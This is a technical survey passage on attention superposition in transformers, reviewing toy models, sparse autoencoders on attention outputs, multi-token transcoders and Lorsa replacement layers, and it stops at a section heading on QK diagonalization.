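# Attention superposition: research on computations spread across attention heads

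## Attention heads, superposition and the first toy models

Attention superposition is the hypothesis that an attention layer in a transformer, the type of neural network behind large language models, carries out more distinct computations than it has attention heads by spreading them over combinations of heads. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic raised it in May 2023 as part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what trained networks compute. If the hypothesis is right, individual heads are the wrong units to study.

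### What a head does

A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds its result back. MLP layers process each position separately, through units called neurons. Attention layers move information between positions. Each attention layer consists of several heads that run in parallel and independently add their outputs to the residual stream.

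A head has two parts. The QK circuit (query and key weights) scores the current position against itself and every earlier one, and a softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern. The OV circuit (value and output weights) determines what the head moves once the pattern is fixed. If x(j) is the residual vector at position j, and A(i, j) is the weight that position i places on position j, the head adds this to position i:

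Σⱼ A(i, j) · W_OV · x(j)

The current position i enters the formula only through A, and the matrix W_OV acts only on the vector at the source position j. Much of the early argument about attention superposition depends on this restriction.

The word "superposition" comes from work on neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) sought to explain why networks often represent many unrelated concepts with a single neuron. It proposed that a layer can represent more features than it has neurons if each feature takes a direction nearly perpendicular to the others. A space of d dimensions has only d exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with d (Chan, 2024, *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*). The overlaps cause errors when several features are active at once. If features are sparse, meaning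 that each is usually inactive, these errors are rare and the benefit of representing more features outweighs them.

### Polysemantic heads, distributed computations and superposition

A polysemantic head performs several unrelated tasks, while a distributed computation is one task that several heads perform together. Attention superposition is a stronger condition than either, because it requires a layer to have more attentional features than heads and to store those features across combinations of heads. An attentional feature is one interpretable rule for where to attend and what to move. A head can be polysemantic without superposition if no other head contributes to its tasks, and heads can share a task even in a layer with enough heads for each feature to have its own.

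Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) point out in *HeadVis* that heads differ from neurons in this respect. A neuron's output is one number multiplied by one fixed direction. If a neuron in a vision model fires for both poetry and dice, later layers receive the same direction in both cases and need other neurons to tell the two apart. A head typically works in a subspace of 64 or 128 dimensions, so it can write the results of two jobs in different directions, and a later layer can read either result from that head alone. A head can therefore be polysemantic without superposition.

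Luger and colleagues add that a polysemantic neuron implies superposition by definition, which is slightly too strong. Chan describes a small network that multiplies x by y by approximating (x+y)²/4 and (x−y)²/4 and subtracting the second from the first. Its neurons respond to both inputs and look polysemantic, but the problem has only two dimensions, and a change of axes recovers them. The January issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) has an odder example, from a one-layer model that the team had pushed towards sparse activations and stripped of the residual path around its MLP layer. One neuron fired weakly for personal pronouns and strongly for the "m" of "diplomacy". No other neuron was active to separate the two, so only the strength of firing distinguished them. The remaining difference between heads and neurons is that a neuron has almost none of the room that a head has to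 keep its jobs separate.

### The claim that attention was neglected

By its own account, Anthropic came to attention superposition late. Chris Olah wrote in the July 2024 issue of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* that a year earlier, superposition would have headed the list of open problems, followed perhaps by scaling the methods to large models, with attention superposition as "a very tertiary challenge". Progress on ordinary superposition had since changed that order. The team had already begun to shift by January 2024, when its update announced three areas of focus for the coming months. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues later recalled in *Progress on Attention* that attention superposition was among that year's priorities. The April 2024 issue of *Circuits Updates* lists attention as one of the main interpretability teams, along with circuits and dictionary learning (the extraction of sparse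 features from activations). The whole group then had 17 people, in a field that Anthropic estimated at perhaps 50 full-time positions.

The claim that attention has been neglected is wrong about attention in general. The 2021 framework covered transformers with only attention layers, partly because the team had had "much less success in understanding MLP layers". Its best-known result concerned induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) traces how experiments on heads became a key method for establishing causes inside transformers. In January 2024, Anthropic still described MLP layers as the part of small, real networks that researchers had mostly been unable to reverse engineer.

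It also made some sense to study heads one at a time. Olah argued in a forum exchange that most induction heads are at least primarily induction heads, even if there is some superposition, and that previous-token heads are an even clearer case.

Researchers lacked a method for finding better units than heads. For an MLP layer, they can train a transcoder, a sparse model that predicts the layer's output from its input and whose units are often easier to interpret than the original neurons. Luger and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that they did not know how to do the equivalent for an attention layer. Researchers also understood single heads less well than the amount of work on them might suggest. In January 2024, Anthropic offered outsiders a set of open problems that included a mechanistic account of "even very simple attentional circuits", covering both what the QK circuit selects and what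 the OV circuit extracts.

### The skip-trigram model of May 2023

The hypothesis first appeared as a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), a collection that the team asked readers to treat like remarks at a lab meeting. Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan proposed that attention heads might represent attentional features in superposition, as neurons do with ordinary features. They needed a task with a known number of attentional features to test this, so they used skip-trigrams.

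A skip-trigram, written [A]…[B]→[C], is a rule that predicts token C when the current token is B and token A occurred somewhere earlier. The 2021 framework described one-layer attention-only transformers as collections of these rules, combined with statistics about which token follows which. The May 2023 team trained small one-layer transformers on random token sequences in which certain skip-trigrams occurred more often than they would by chance.

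They chose rules that would be awkward for a single head to implement, such as [0]…[1]→[4] and [0]…[2]→[5]. Both rules use the same earlier token, [0], but the correct prediction depends on the current token. The team called such sets "OV-incoherent". Suppose one head attends to [0] from both [1] and [2]. W_OV acts only on the source token, so if the head pushes towards [4] after [1], it also pushes towards [4] after [2], where the correct prediction is [5]. If it pushes towards [4] and [5] together, it promotes a wrong token alongside the right one in both cases. The QK circuit can make the push stronger at one token than at the other, but it cannot change its direction.

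With one head per rule, the conflict disappears. When there were more incompatible rules than heads, the team found that the trained models spread the rules out, encoding each trigram across at least two heads. They read this as superposition and warned that anyone who interprets only part of such a circuit can be misled. Their diagrams of which head did what became unreadable as the number of rules grew, although they reported hints of an underlying geometric order.

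### The correction of July 2023

Two months later, Tom Conerly, Jermyn and Olah reported in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023) that they had not understood the algorithm in the first model. They had since worked out a simpler model, in which two heads are enough to achieve zero loss on a large number of OV-incoherent skip-trigrams.

Head 0 attends only from the current token to itself. It raises the logit (the score before conversion to a probability) of the token that would complete the trigram, which is [4] after [1] and [5] after [2]. If [0] is present, head 1 attends to it and writes nothing. If [0] is absent, head 1 attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of head 0's output. With an illustrative logit of 6, the two heads' outputs sum as follows.

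| Context | Current token | Head 0 | Head 1 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0] present | [1] | +6 on [4] | 0 | +6 on [4] |
| [0] present | [2] | +6 on [5] | 0 | +6 on [5] |
| [0] absent | [1] | +6 on [4] | −6 on [4] | 0 |
| [0] absent | [2] | +6 on [5] | −6 on [5] | 0 |

In a vocabulary of ten tokens, a logit of 6 for the correct token and 0 for the other nine gives the correct token a probability of about 98%. If all ten logits are 0, each token gets a probability of 10%, which is the right answer when the next token is random. Together, the heads make the prediction if [0] is present and cancel it otherwise.

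The cancellation undermines the counting argument from May. A third rule, [0]…[3]→[6], can be added without a third head, by putting one more entry in head 0's table of predictions and its negative in head 1's. The number of skip-trigrams can therefore far exceed the number of heads without the kind of compression described in the 2022 work on neurons. For this reason, the three authors wrote that they were no longer certain "attention head superposition" was the best description, at least in the strict sense of features as directions in activation space.

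The warning about single heads has held up better than the label. Someone who looked only at head 0 would conclude that the model always predicts [4] after [1], while someone who looked only at head 1 would find a head that suppresses correct answers. Neither description captures the behaviour, because the computation is spread across both heads. Trained models were messier than this algorithm, with each head handling a subset of the skip-trigrams instead of taking one of the two roles.

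### Responses from outside Anthropic

Lauren Greenspan and Keith Wynroe tried a task where heads would have to cooperate for a different reason. They fixed the token the model looks back from and made the answer depend on two earlier tokens at once. Each sequence contained two signal tokens drawn from [1] to [4], and each of the ten possible unordered pairs had its own correct completion. They called the result "OV-coherent" superposition.

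Their two-head model solved the task by having the heads attend to tokens in different orders of priority. One head attended to [2] if it was present, otherwise to [3], then [4], then [1]. The other used roughly the reverse order, so together they covered both signal tokens. Each head boosted the completions compatible with the token it attended to, and only the correct completion was boosted by both.

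A commenter on the forum where they published pointed out that a single head can do this if it has at least four dimensions. The head attends equally to all signal tokens, and each token raises every pair that contains it. If [1] and [4] are present, the pair (1, 4) gets two contributions and every other pair gets at most one, with a small adjustment for repeated tokens. Greenspan and Wynroe agreed, but noted that two one-dimensional heads also solved the task, and heads that small can't use the simple method. The commenter also argued, against both toy models, that an algorithm spread across several heads in a way nobody yet understands does not prove superposition, because the observer may have picked the wrong units. Chan makes a related argument about skip-trigrams. Softmax lets one token draw attention away from another, so even a one-layer transformer is more than a sum of skip-trigram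 rules. Head 1 in the July algorithm relies on this effect, since the presence of [0] draws its attention away from the current token.

Other researchers used the May task and tried to undo the spreading. *Gated Attention Blocks*, a project from the summer 2023 cohort of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, replaced an attention layer with one that had twice as many heads and trained it to reproduce the original's outputs. Each new head had a gate for every pair of positions, with a value between 0 and 1 that multiplied the attention weight. A sparsity penalty across heads discouraged several gates from opening for the same pair, which pushed each rule towards a single head.

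In the main experiment, a four-head model learned five OV-incoherent skip-trigrams. Four each depended on a single head, and the fifth depended on all four heads. In the eight-head replacement model, each skip-trigram had its own head, and the correct completion still had the highest logit whichever other heads the researchers silenced.

That test can miss the role of other heads. Head 0 in Anthropic's July algorithm would pass it for every rule, because its prediction is correct whenever [0] is present. The other heads' cancellation matters only when [0] is absent, so removing those heads on a sequence that contains [0] cannot reveal it. The project also did not thoroughly compare the replacement with a layer that had more heads and no penalty, establish that the replacement works by the same internal steps as the original, or test the Greenspan and Wynroe type of task. The experiment shows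 that a penalty can produce a layer with one rule per head, but not that the rules were the original layer's units, which the two-head solution gives some reason to doubt.

### Five features in two heads

Anthropic's toy model of January 2024 avoids this difficulty because its designers fixed the true units in advance. They generated five attentional features, each with its own attention pattern and its own random OV matrix, both highly sparse. They applied all five to a residual stream of random numbers, summed the results and passed the sum through a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. A second model was trained to reproduce this output with only two heads. It learned two mixing weights per feature and used the same weights to combine the five attention patterns into two and the five OV matrices into two.

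The consequences follow from a line of algebra. Write m(f) for the pair of mixing weights that belongs to feature f, A(f) for its attention pattern and W(f) for its OV matrix. Before the ReLU, the two heads together produce

Σ over f and g of [m(f) · m(g)] × A(f) applied with W(g).

When f and g are the same feature, the term moves the right information along the right pattern. When they differ, the term is interference, because it moves the information of feature g to wherever feature f attends. The dot product m(f) · m(g) sets the size of the interference. Perpendicular mixing weights would remove it, but the weights for the five features lie in a plane, which has room for only two perpendicular directions.

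The team plotted the learned weights as five points in that plane, and the geometry strongly resembled that of the 2022 paper, in which features in superposition often formed regular polyhedra. Five unit vectors spaced evenly around a circle each have dot products of about 0.31 with their two neighbours and −0.81 with the other two.

The effect depended on sparse OV circuits. With dense ones, the team usually saw no signs of superposition. This is probably because sparse matrices write to few coordinates, so wanted and unwanted outputs mostly land in different places, and the ReLU can set negative unwanted values to zero. Dense matrices write all outputs to the same coordinates, and the ReLU cannot separate them once they are added together.

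This is a much better example of superposition than the skip-trigrams, because it has more features than heads by construction and a shared, overlapping code. But it is less like a real attention layer. The experiment supplies the model's five attention patterns, so no QK circuit has to compute them. Weights that point in all directions around a circle also include negative ones, so a blended pattern can contain negative attention, which a softmax never produces. Jermyn and colleagues nonetheless cite the toy model as one reason for making attention superposition a priority, and one of their later tools for real language models combines attention patterns in the same linear way. Luger and colleagues doubt that such toy models capture anything that real heads do.

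## Sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs

The designers of Anthropic's toy model built five attentional features into it, but nobody knows a real language model's features in advance, so researchers need a way to find them. By early 2024, they commonly did this in MLP layers and the residual stream with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski et al., 2024) was the first broad study of the method on attention layers. It focused mostly on GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with about 100 million parameters. Other researchers were training such SAEs at the time, including Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), whose *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* covered all 12 attention layers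 of the same model. The Kissane study did more with the features it found.

### How the method works

GPT-2 Small has 12 heads in each layer. At each token position, a head's attention-weighted sum of value vectors is a 64-dimensional vector called z. An output matrix, W_O, then maps the z vectors of all heads into the residual stream. Kissane and colleagues stop before that step. They join the 12 z vectors end to end into one vector of 768 numbers, z_cat, and train an SAE to reconstruct it:

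z_cat ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

Each d is a dictionary direction of length 1, each f is the activation (zero or positive) of the feature with that direction, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the reconstruction error and the activations, so only a few features are active on any token. Most of the GPT-2 Small dictionaries had 24,576 directions.

An SAE trained on a single head could only find directions inside that head's 64 dimensions. In the joined space, every direction has a slice for each head, so a feature that three heads write together can appear as one dictionary entry. The layer's final output is a linear function of z_cat, so the team expected the same features on either side of W_O. They trained the SAE before W_O because that step sums the heads' contributions, which removes the per-head slices.

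The slices show how much of a feature belongs to each head. Write d(i, k) for the slice of feature i that falls on head k. The head's share of the feature is the length of that slice divided by the summed lengths of all the slices:

h(i, k) = ‖d(i, k)‖ / Σⱼ ‖d(i, j)‖

Suppose a layer has four heads and a feature's slices have lengths 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.1. The lengths sum to 1.6, so the shares are about 56%, 19%, 19% and 6%. This formula gives small slices more weight than squared length would. In a 12-head layer, if a feature has one slice of length 0.9 that makes up 81% of its squared length, and the rest is spread evenly over the other 11 heads, the main head's share is only 38%. A modest top share is therefore weak evidence that a feature depends on several heads.

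A second technique, direct feature attribution, traces a feature's activation on a particular text. Before the final ReLU, and leaving aside constants, the activation is the dot product of z_cat with the feature's encoder vector w, so it splits into one term per head. Each head's z is itself a weighted sum over source positions, so each term splits again. Through head k, source position s contributes this much to feature i at position t:

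A_k(t, s) × [w(i, k) · v_k(s)]

Here A_k(t, s) is the attention weight and v_k(s) is the value vector. One feature in a small two-layer model predicts "board" by induction. It fires on the second "black" in a text where "blackboard" has already occurred. Attribution traces its activation mainly to earlier "board" tokens, and a known induction head accounts for 94% of the variance in that activation.

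### Quality of the features

The team measured sparsity by L0, the average number of features active at once. To measure fidelity, they replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and checked how well the model still predicted text. They scored this on a scale from 0%, as bad as setting the activations to zero, to 100%, no damage. To assess interpretability, two of the researchers inspected 30 randomly chosen features per layer and looked for one clear pattern in each feature's strongest examples and in a sample of weaker ones.

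| Model and layer | L0 | Loss recovered | Judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, layer 0 | 3 | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 5 | 20 | 85% | 80% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 8 | 20 | 76% | 60% |
| GPT-2 Small, layer 11 | 8 | 89% | 63% |
| Gemma-2B, layer 6 | 90 | 75% | 66% |

Across the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, an average of 80% of features were interpretable. The figures for individual layers are rough because each is based on only 30 features. The 95% confidence interval is 41% to 77% for layer 8, and 47% to 83% for the one layer studied in Gemma-2B, a Google model with about 20 times as many parameters. The raters left out dead features, which almost never activate. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge that zeroing a whole layer may be too harsh a baseline, and a harsh baseline makes any reconstruction look better.

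### The census of heads

Krzyzanowski then used the head shares to inspect all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. For each head, he took the ten features with the highest share and checked by hand whether they had anything in common. Heads in the first layers mostly had features for single tokens and pairs of tokens. Those in the middle layers had more abstract features, such as ones for phrases that give reasons, and those in the last layer had mostly grammatical features. The method also recovered heads that earlier studies had identified, including induction heads and previous-token heads.

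In 14 heads, all ten top features were closely related. Another eight heads had one or two exceptions, and in four the features formed exactly two groups. Based on the 14, the paper estimates that about 90% of the heads are polysemantic. A head counted as polysemantic when its top features suggested unrelated jobs, which the inspector had to judge by interpreting the features.

The team checked one case without SAEs. The features of head 10.2 (layer 10, head 2, counting from zero) suggested that it both copies digits from earlier in the text and completes web addresses. On synthetic texts for each task, removing head 10.2 worsened predictions more than removing any other head in its layer.

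The 90% estimate depends on how broadly one defines a job. All ten features of head 5.10 track the context of the text, but the census lists the head as polysemantic because some of those contexts are unrelated. Kissane and colleagues concede that it could just as well be a general "context" head. Counting the eight near-misses as single-role heads would lower the estimate to about 85%. The census also probably misses some polysemantic heads, because a head's less prominent jobs may not appear among the ten features examined.

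### Two induction heads and the word "and"

Language models have many induction heads that seem to do the same thing. GPT-2 Small has two in layer 5, heads 5.1 and 5.5, but their top features suggested that they differ. Head 5.1's top features mostly fired when at least two tokens in a row matched an earlier passage, as in "A B C … A B", where the next token should be C.

The researchers tested this on random repeated tokens and scored each head by its attention to the token that induction would predict next. When the match grew from one token to two or more, head 5.1's score rose from below 0.3 to above 0.7, while head 5.5 already scored 0.7 with one matching token. They then took real text with long matches and changed one token to leave only a one-token match. Head 5.1's score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5.5 still scored 0.43. The heads' roles overlap, but head 5.1 depends much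 more on a match of at least two tokens.

The other case study addressed an open question about the best-known circuit in GPT-2 Small, which completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom left the house, Anna handed the keys to" with "Tom". The first study of this circuit found that induction heads detect the repeated name and pass on a "positional signal", which later heads use to avoid that name. It did not establish what the signal was.

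Kissane and colleagues deleted the layer-5 features one at a time and found three that mattered. All three fire on repeated tokens, depending on whether the earlier occurrence came before or after an "and". This suggested that the signal encodes the name's place relative to "and", not its position in the sentence.

They tested the idea without SAEs by replacing the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the repeated name with those from a different prompt. They then measured the logit difference, which is the correct name's logit minus the repeated name's, on a scale where zeroing those outputs gives 0%. When the other prompt had new names and extra filler text but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and", the model retained 93% of the difference. Changing only "and" to "alongside" reduced this to 43%. Other replacements for "and" gave between 29% ("including") and 68% ("plus"), so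 the signal does not depend strictly on the word "and".

The SAEs did not cover the whole circuit because their reconstructions were too poor to use in layer 0 and in the later layers, which contain the heads that produce the name.

### What this implies for superposition

The census is evidence only of polysemanticity. It selected the features that depend most on a single head, so it was very unlikely to find superposition. Kissane and colleagues acknowledge this in their appendix.

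Features that draw on several heads are more relevant to attention superposition. *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs* (2024), the team's first post on the method, called the per-head slices a promising way to investigate it. The paper describes one multi-head feature in detail, again from the two-layer model. The feature fires inside questions that begin with "Which" and raises the probability of a question mark. Three heads each account for more than 10% of the variance in its activation, and together they mostly move information from the word "Which".

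This is a distributed computation, but it may not be superposition, since all three heads might do the same job redundantly. The SAE may also have merged functions that are separate in the model. If two heads do different jobs that nearly always occur together, the sparsity penalty favours one dictionary entry for both.

Having 24,576 features in a layer of 12 heads does not prove superposition, because an SAE feature is a single direction in the output and one attentional feature can write in many directions. In the two-layer model, 586 features had a share of at least 60% in a single induction head. Of these, 450 passed an automatic test for predicting one particular token by induction, compared with 3 of 500 control features. The induction rule alone can account for all 450.

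### Larger models and open releases

Attention outputs are harder to cover with a dictionary than other activations. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, measured effective rank, which estimates how many dimensions a set of activations uses. Attention outputs used about 60% of the available dimensions, compared with about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. SAEs trained on activations of low effective rank also had more dead features. In an SAE with a million features trained on Llama-3.1-8B, dead features fell from 87% to below 1% when the team initialised the dictionary directions inside the subspace that the activations occupy and changed the optimiser.

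Wang and colleagues suggest that attention superposition explains the low rank, because heads that share features would write to overlapping subspaces. They did not test this, and redundant heads would produce the same overlap.

Researchers no longer have to train these SAEs themselves. The largest recent release, Google's *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), covers every layer of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. It trains the attention SAEs on joined head outputs before W_O, as Kissane and colleagues did, so anyone can compute head shares from the published weights. Every layer has dictionaries of about 16,000 and 256,000 features. The paper reports interpretability scores only for residual-stream SAEs, not for the attention SAEs. For the 4-billion-parameter chat model, the attention SAEs are in the folders "attn_out" and "attn_out_all" of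 Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* repository.

### The missing QK circuit

An attention-output SAE describes what a layer wrote, and direct feature attribution identifies the tokens it came from. Both take the attention pattern as given. Kissane and colleagues list the QK circuit, which computes that pattern, among what they leave unexplained. They made one small start in the name-completion circuit, where eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variance in one component of a later head's attention scores.

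*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) used the weights of GPT-2 Small to calculate which pairs of input features attract attention to each other, and whether the attended feature then raises or lowers a given output feature. Many output features fit skip-trigram rules. For example, one fires on "then" if "If" came earlier. For most features, about 100 such rules gave a good description, though the fit was worse in later layers. The test was also fairly easy, since the rules only had to separate a feature's strongest activations from cases where it was inactive.

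Friedman and colleagues also found absence rules, in which a feature fires unless a particular word appears earlier. One feature fires at the end of web addresses, but an earlier "twitter" draws attention away and suppresses it. Most SAE studies look only at the examples that activate a feature most strongly, and they are unlikely to reveal such a rule because the suppressing word is usually missing from those examples. But Friedman and colleagues trained a separate SAE for each head, so their method cannot find features that span heads. They leave attention superposition to future work.

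In April 2025, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic reported adding features from attention-output SAEs to attribution graphs, which are diagrams of how features influence one another on a single prompt. Their earlier graphs contained only features from MLP layers, and each link between two features summed over every path through the attention heads. The new features showed at which layer and token position attention acted. The researchers found this moderately useful, but less so than they had expected, because the attention features often resembled features already in the graph or were easy to guess from them.

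The SAEs also didn't explain why a head attends where it does, and they showed a feature's activity only on the query side, at the token that receives the information. A feature's head shares are fixed because they come from the dictionary's weights, but the heads that actually drive the feature can differ from prompt to prompt. For these reasons the team generally preferred multi-token transcoders, which learn a fixed combination of heads for each feature and show both where information comes from and where it goes. The SAEs' one practical advantage is that they can learn from one token position at a time, while multi-token transcoders need whole contexts.

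## Learned replacements for attention layers

Unlike an attention-output SAE, a learned replacement has to predict a layer's output from its input, so it must model how information moves between tokens. If it does this with simple parts, those parts are candidates for the layer's attentional features.

### A wider attention layer

Jermyn and colleagues first tried the most direct version of this idea. They built an attention layer with many more heads than the original, trained it to reproduce the original's outputs and treated each new head as one attentional feature. A wide layer can be as tangled as a narrow one, so training also had to penalise complexity. Of the penalties they studied, one had all the theoretical properties they wanted:

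[‖W_QK‖ · ‖W_OV‖]^β, with β between 1/2 and 1

W_QK combines a head's query and key weights. ‖W‖ here is the nuclear norm (the sum of a matrix's singular values), which grows with the number of directions a matrix uses and their strength.

A simple calculation shows why β should be between 1/2 and 1. Suppose every direction has a strength of 1, so that the nuclear norm equals the rank. Two unrelated skip-trigrams in separate heads have a total penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single head that holds both needs two directions in each circuit, so its penalty is (2 × 2)^β. This is more than 2 if β is above 1/2, so the penalty favours separate heads. In an induction rule, any of N possible matches can trigger the copying of any of M directions. One head can do this with a penalty of (N × M)^β. Rank-1 heads would need one head per combination, with a total penalty of N × M. This is larger if β is below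 1, so the penalty favours keeping the induction rule in one head.

Some heads in the trained replacement implemented specific skip-trigrams, and others appeared to perform induction, but the results were always somewhat messy. The team struggled to train large numbers of heads efficiently and had no clear metric for choosing among many possible designs. They blamed these problems more on the training setup than on the idea, and turned to narrower experiments.

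### Multi-token transcoders

A multi-token transcoder borrows the original layer's attention patterns and learns only how to combine them. It works in three steps:

1. At each source position j, an encoder computes an activation a_f(j) for every feature f, much as an SAE does.
2. Each feature has a "head loading vector", with one weight m(f, h) for each head h of the original layer. These weights mix the heads' attention patterns into a single pattern for the feature, which carries its activations to later positions.
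3. At the destination position i, a decoder multiplies each feature's incoming activation by that feature's output direction d_f and sums the results.

The whole calculation is

output(i) ≈ Σ_f [ Σⱼ ( Σ_h m(f, h) · A_h(i, j) ) · a_f(j) ] · d_f

A mixture of attention heads can separate a relevant token from a distractor better than any head in it. For example, one head might place a weight of 0.6 on the relevant token and 0.3 on the distractor, while another places 0.1 on the relevant token and 0.3 on the distractor. Subtracting the second pattern from the first leaves 0.5 on the relevant token and 0 on the distractor.

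Jermyn and colleagues trained transcoders with 100,000 features on single layers of an 18-layer model. Many features had clear attention patterns, including one that attended to surprising inputs, such as the occasional 2 in a list of 1s. Induction features relied mainly on known induction heads. A common type of feature attended positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one, which no single head can do. The team did not know what these features were for.

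To test for superposition, they trained a second version in which each feature could use only one head. At equal error, its L0 was usually 2–4 times as high. Its features also looked worse, and much more often attended between tokens that seemed unrelated. One likely reason for the higher L0 is that any feature needing two heads has to be split into two single-head features.

The team called this result a moderate update towards attention superposition. They gave it extra weight because the transcoder mixes attention patterns in the same way as their toy model with five features in two heads. But the transcoder assumes linear mixing, so its success cannot rule out other ways that heads might combine. Redundancy could also produce part of the gap. If a layer has two imperfect induction heads, a feature that can average them will outperform one limited to a single head, even if the layer has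 enough heads for every function. The result is therefore stronger evidence for distributed computation than for superposition.

### What moves together

The team used the same transcoders to test whether the choice of where to attend and the choice of what to move belong in one unit. If the two choices were independent, researchers could find features with an ordinary SAE and then work out which heads move them. To try this, the team trained an encoder only as an SAE, then fitted a single-head transcoder's decoder to its features. These features were much harder to interpret than those of a normal single-head transcoder. The hybrid's error was somewhat lower when very few features were active, but otherwise it was about the same or substantially higher. The team concluded that the two choices are probably coupled.

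The researchers also examined how much information a typical attentional feature moves. Each transcoder feature has only one output direction, so a broad rule such as induction should appear as a cluster of features with nearly the same head loadings. They expected many small clusters for skip-trigrams and a few large ones for copying. Instead, cluster sizes followed a smooth power law, which suggests that attentional features have no preferred OV rank.

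Studying one layer at a time might have blurred the clusters, so the team trained SAEs on the joined value vectors of all heads in layer 4, in layer 10, and in both layers together. The team chose these layers because they contained the clearest induction heads. The two-layer SAE produced the same smooth distribution and needed only about half the combined L0 of the two single-layer SAEs at equal error.

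Jermyn and colleagues considered the joint SAE's lower L0 significant evidence of attention representations that span layers. It is weaker evidence that the layers compute something jointly, because both compute their value vectors from the residual stream, and layer 10 can still read much of what layer 4 read. If both layers read exactly the same information, the separate SAEs would count each feature twice and the joint SAE would count it once, which would also halve the L0.

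### Lorsa

In the same month, a team at Fudan University and the Shanghai Innovation Institute released a replacement layer that did train successfully. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, called it Low-Rank Sparse Attention, or Lorsa. It has thousands of heads, each with a rank-1 OV circuit that reads one direction, v, and writes one direction, o. The activation of Lorsa head u at position i is

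z_u(i) = Σⱼ A_u(i, j) · [v_u · x(j)]

At each position, Lorsa keeps only the K heads with the largest activations. It multiplies each kept head's activation, z_u(i), by that head's output direction and sums the results. Training minimises the difference between this sum and the original layer's output.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Original heads per layer | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
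| Separate QK circuits in Lorsa | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active per token (K) | 64 | 128 |

Unlike a multi-token transcoder, Lorsa learns its own QK circuits. Giving each of its thousands of heads a full-sized QK circuit would take too many computing resources, so heads share QK weights in groups of 64 in Pythia-160M and 128 in Llama-3.1-8B. Lorsa therefore has hundreds of times more heads than the original layer, but only eight times as many attention patterns. He and colleagues acknowledge that each group is almost identical to an ordinary head with a sparsity constraint on each dimension of its OV circuit.

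The team also trained a version whose QK weights were frozen copies of the original heads' weights. This version left 12.4% of the variance in the output unexplained, compared with 11.2% when those weights were trainable. He and colleagues concluded that Lorsa learns QK information that the original parameters lack. But the difference is small, and the frozen version ties each Lorsa head to one original head's pattern, as Anthropic's single-head transcoder did. Restricting features to one head seems to worsen results less here than in Anthropic's test, although the two teams used different models and measures.

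#### How Lorsa heads map onto original heads

One Lorsa head in Pythia-160M performs induction only for the word "you". It attends from words such as "thank" or "with" to an earlier "you" that followed the same word, and raises the probability of "you". Its output comes almost equally from two of the original induction heads, 5.0 and 5.7.

To measure such splits across all the Lorsa heads in Pythia-160M, the team expressed each original head's output as a combination of the Lorsa heads' outputs. This gave every original head a share of each Lorsa head, averaged over more than a million tokens. They then counted how many original heads were needed to exceed 90% of each Lorsa head's total. About half the Lorsa heads needed one original head, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three and an eighth needed more.

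The paper's main text reports that about 25% of its Lorsa heads are spread across several attention heads, but by this count the figure is about half. The 25% matches the share that needs three or more. The count depends on the 90% threshold, since a Lorsa head with shares of 85% and 15% counts as needing two heads. Neither figure distinguishes superposition from redundancy.

#### Interpretability and arithmetic

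He and colleagues compared Lorsa heads with features from attention-output SAEs of the same size. GPT-4o wrote an explanation of each head or feature from examples, then used the explanation to predict activations or attention contributions on other text. In 24 layer-by-layer comparisons, Lorsa scored significantly higher in 6 and lower in 3, with 15 ties. Lorsa heads are therefore about as easy to interpret as SAE features. Each head also has only one attention pattern, while an SAE feature can draw on several.

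In Llama-3.1-8B, the team found Lorsa heads that fetch numbers for arithmetic. On the prompt "36+62=", three of them respond to the first number. One is active if the number lies between 27 and 43, another if it ends in 4, 5 or 6, and the third if it ends in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 meets all three conditions. Three other heads identify 62 in the same way. No single head identifies either number, so the computation still depends on a combination of heads even after Lorsa has separated the layer into simple parts.

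Most Lorsa heads were inactive, as were most features in the attention-output SAEs. Wang and colleagues, from the same team, later adapted their remedy for dead SAE features to Lorsa. The adapted method divides the Lorsa heads among the original heads and initializes each group inside the subspace its original head uses. The team's documentation, OpenMOSS's *Low-Rank Sparse Attention (Lorsa)*, strongly recommends initializing Lorsa from the original attention weights. This gives training a better starting point but also ties each Lorsa head to one original head at the outset. That tie alone could lower counts of how many heads a feature spans.

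He, Wang and colleagues (2026) published a later version of the Lorsa paper under the same title at the International Conference on Learning Representations. It adds "subtoken induction heads", which match characters instead of whole tokens.

### Why a head attends where it does

Multi-token transcoders inherit their attention patterns, so they cannot explain how those patterns arise. Jermyn and colleagues illustrated this limitation with multiple-choice questions, where all of the interesting logic is in how the model decides which answer to attend to.

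#### QK diagonalization

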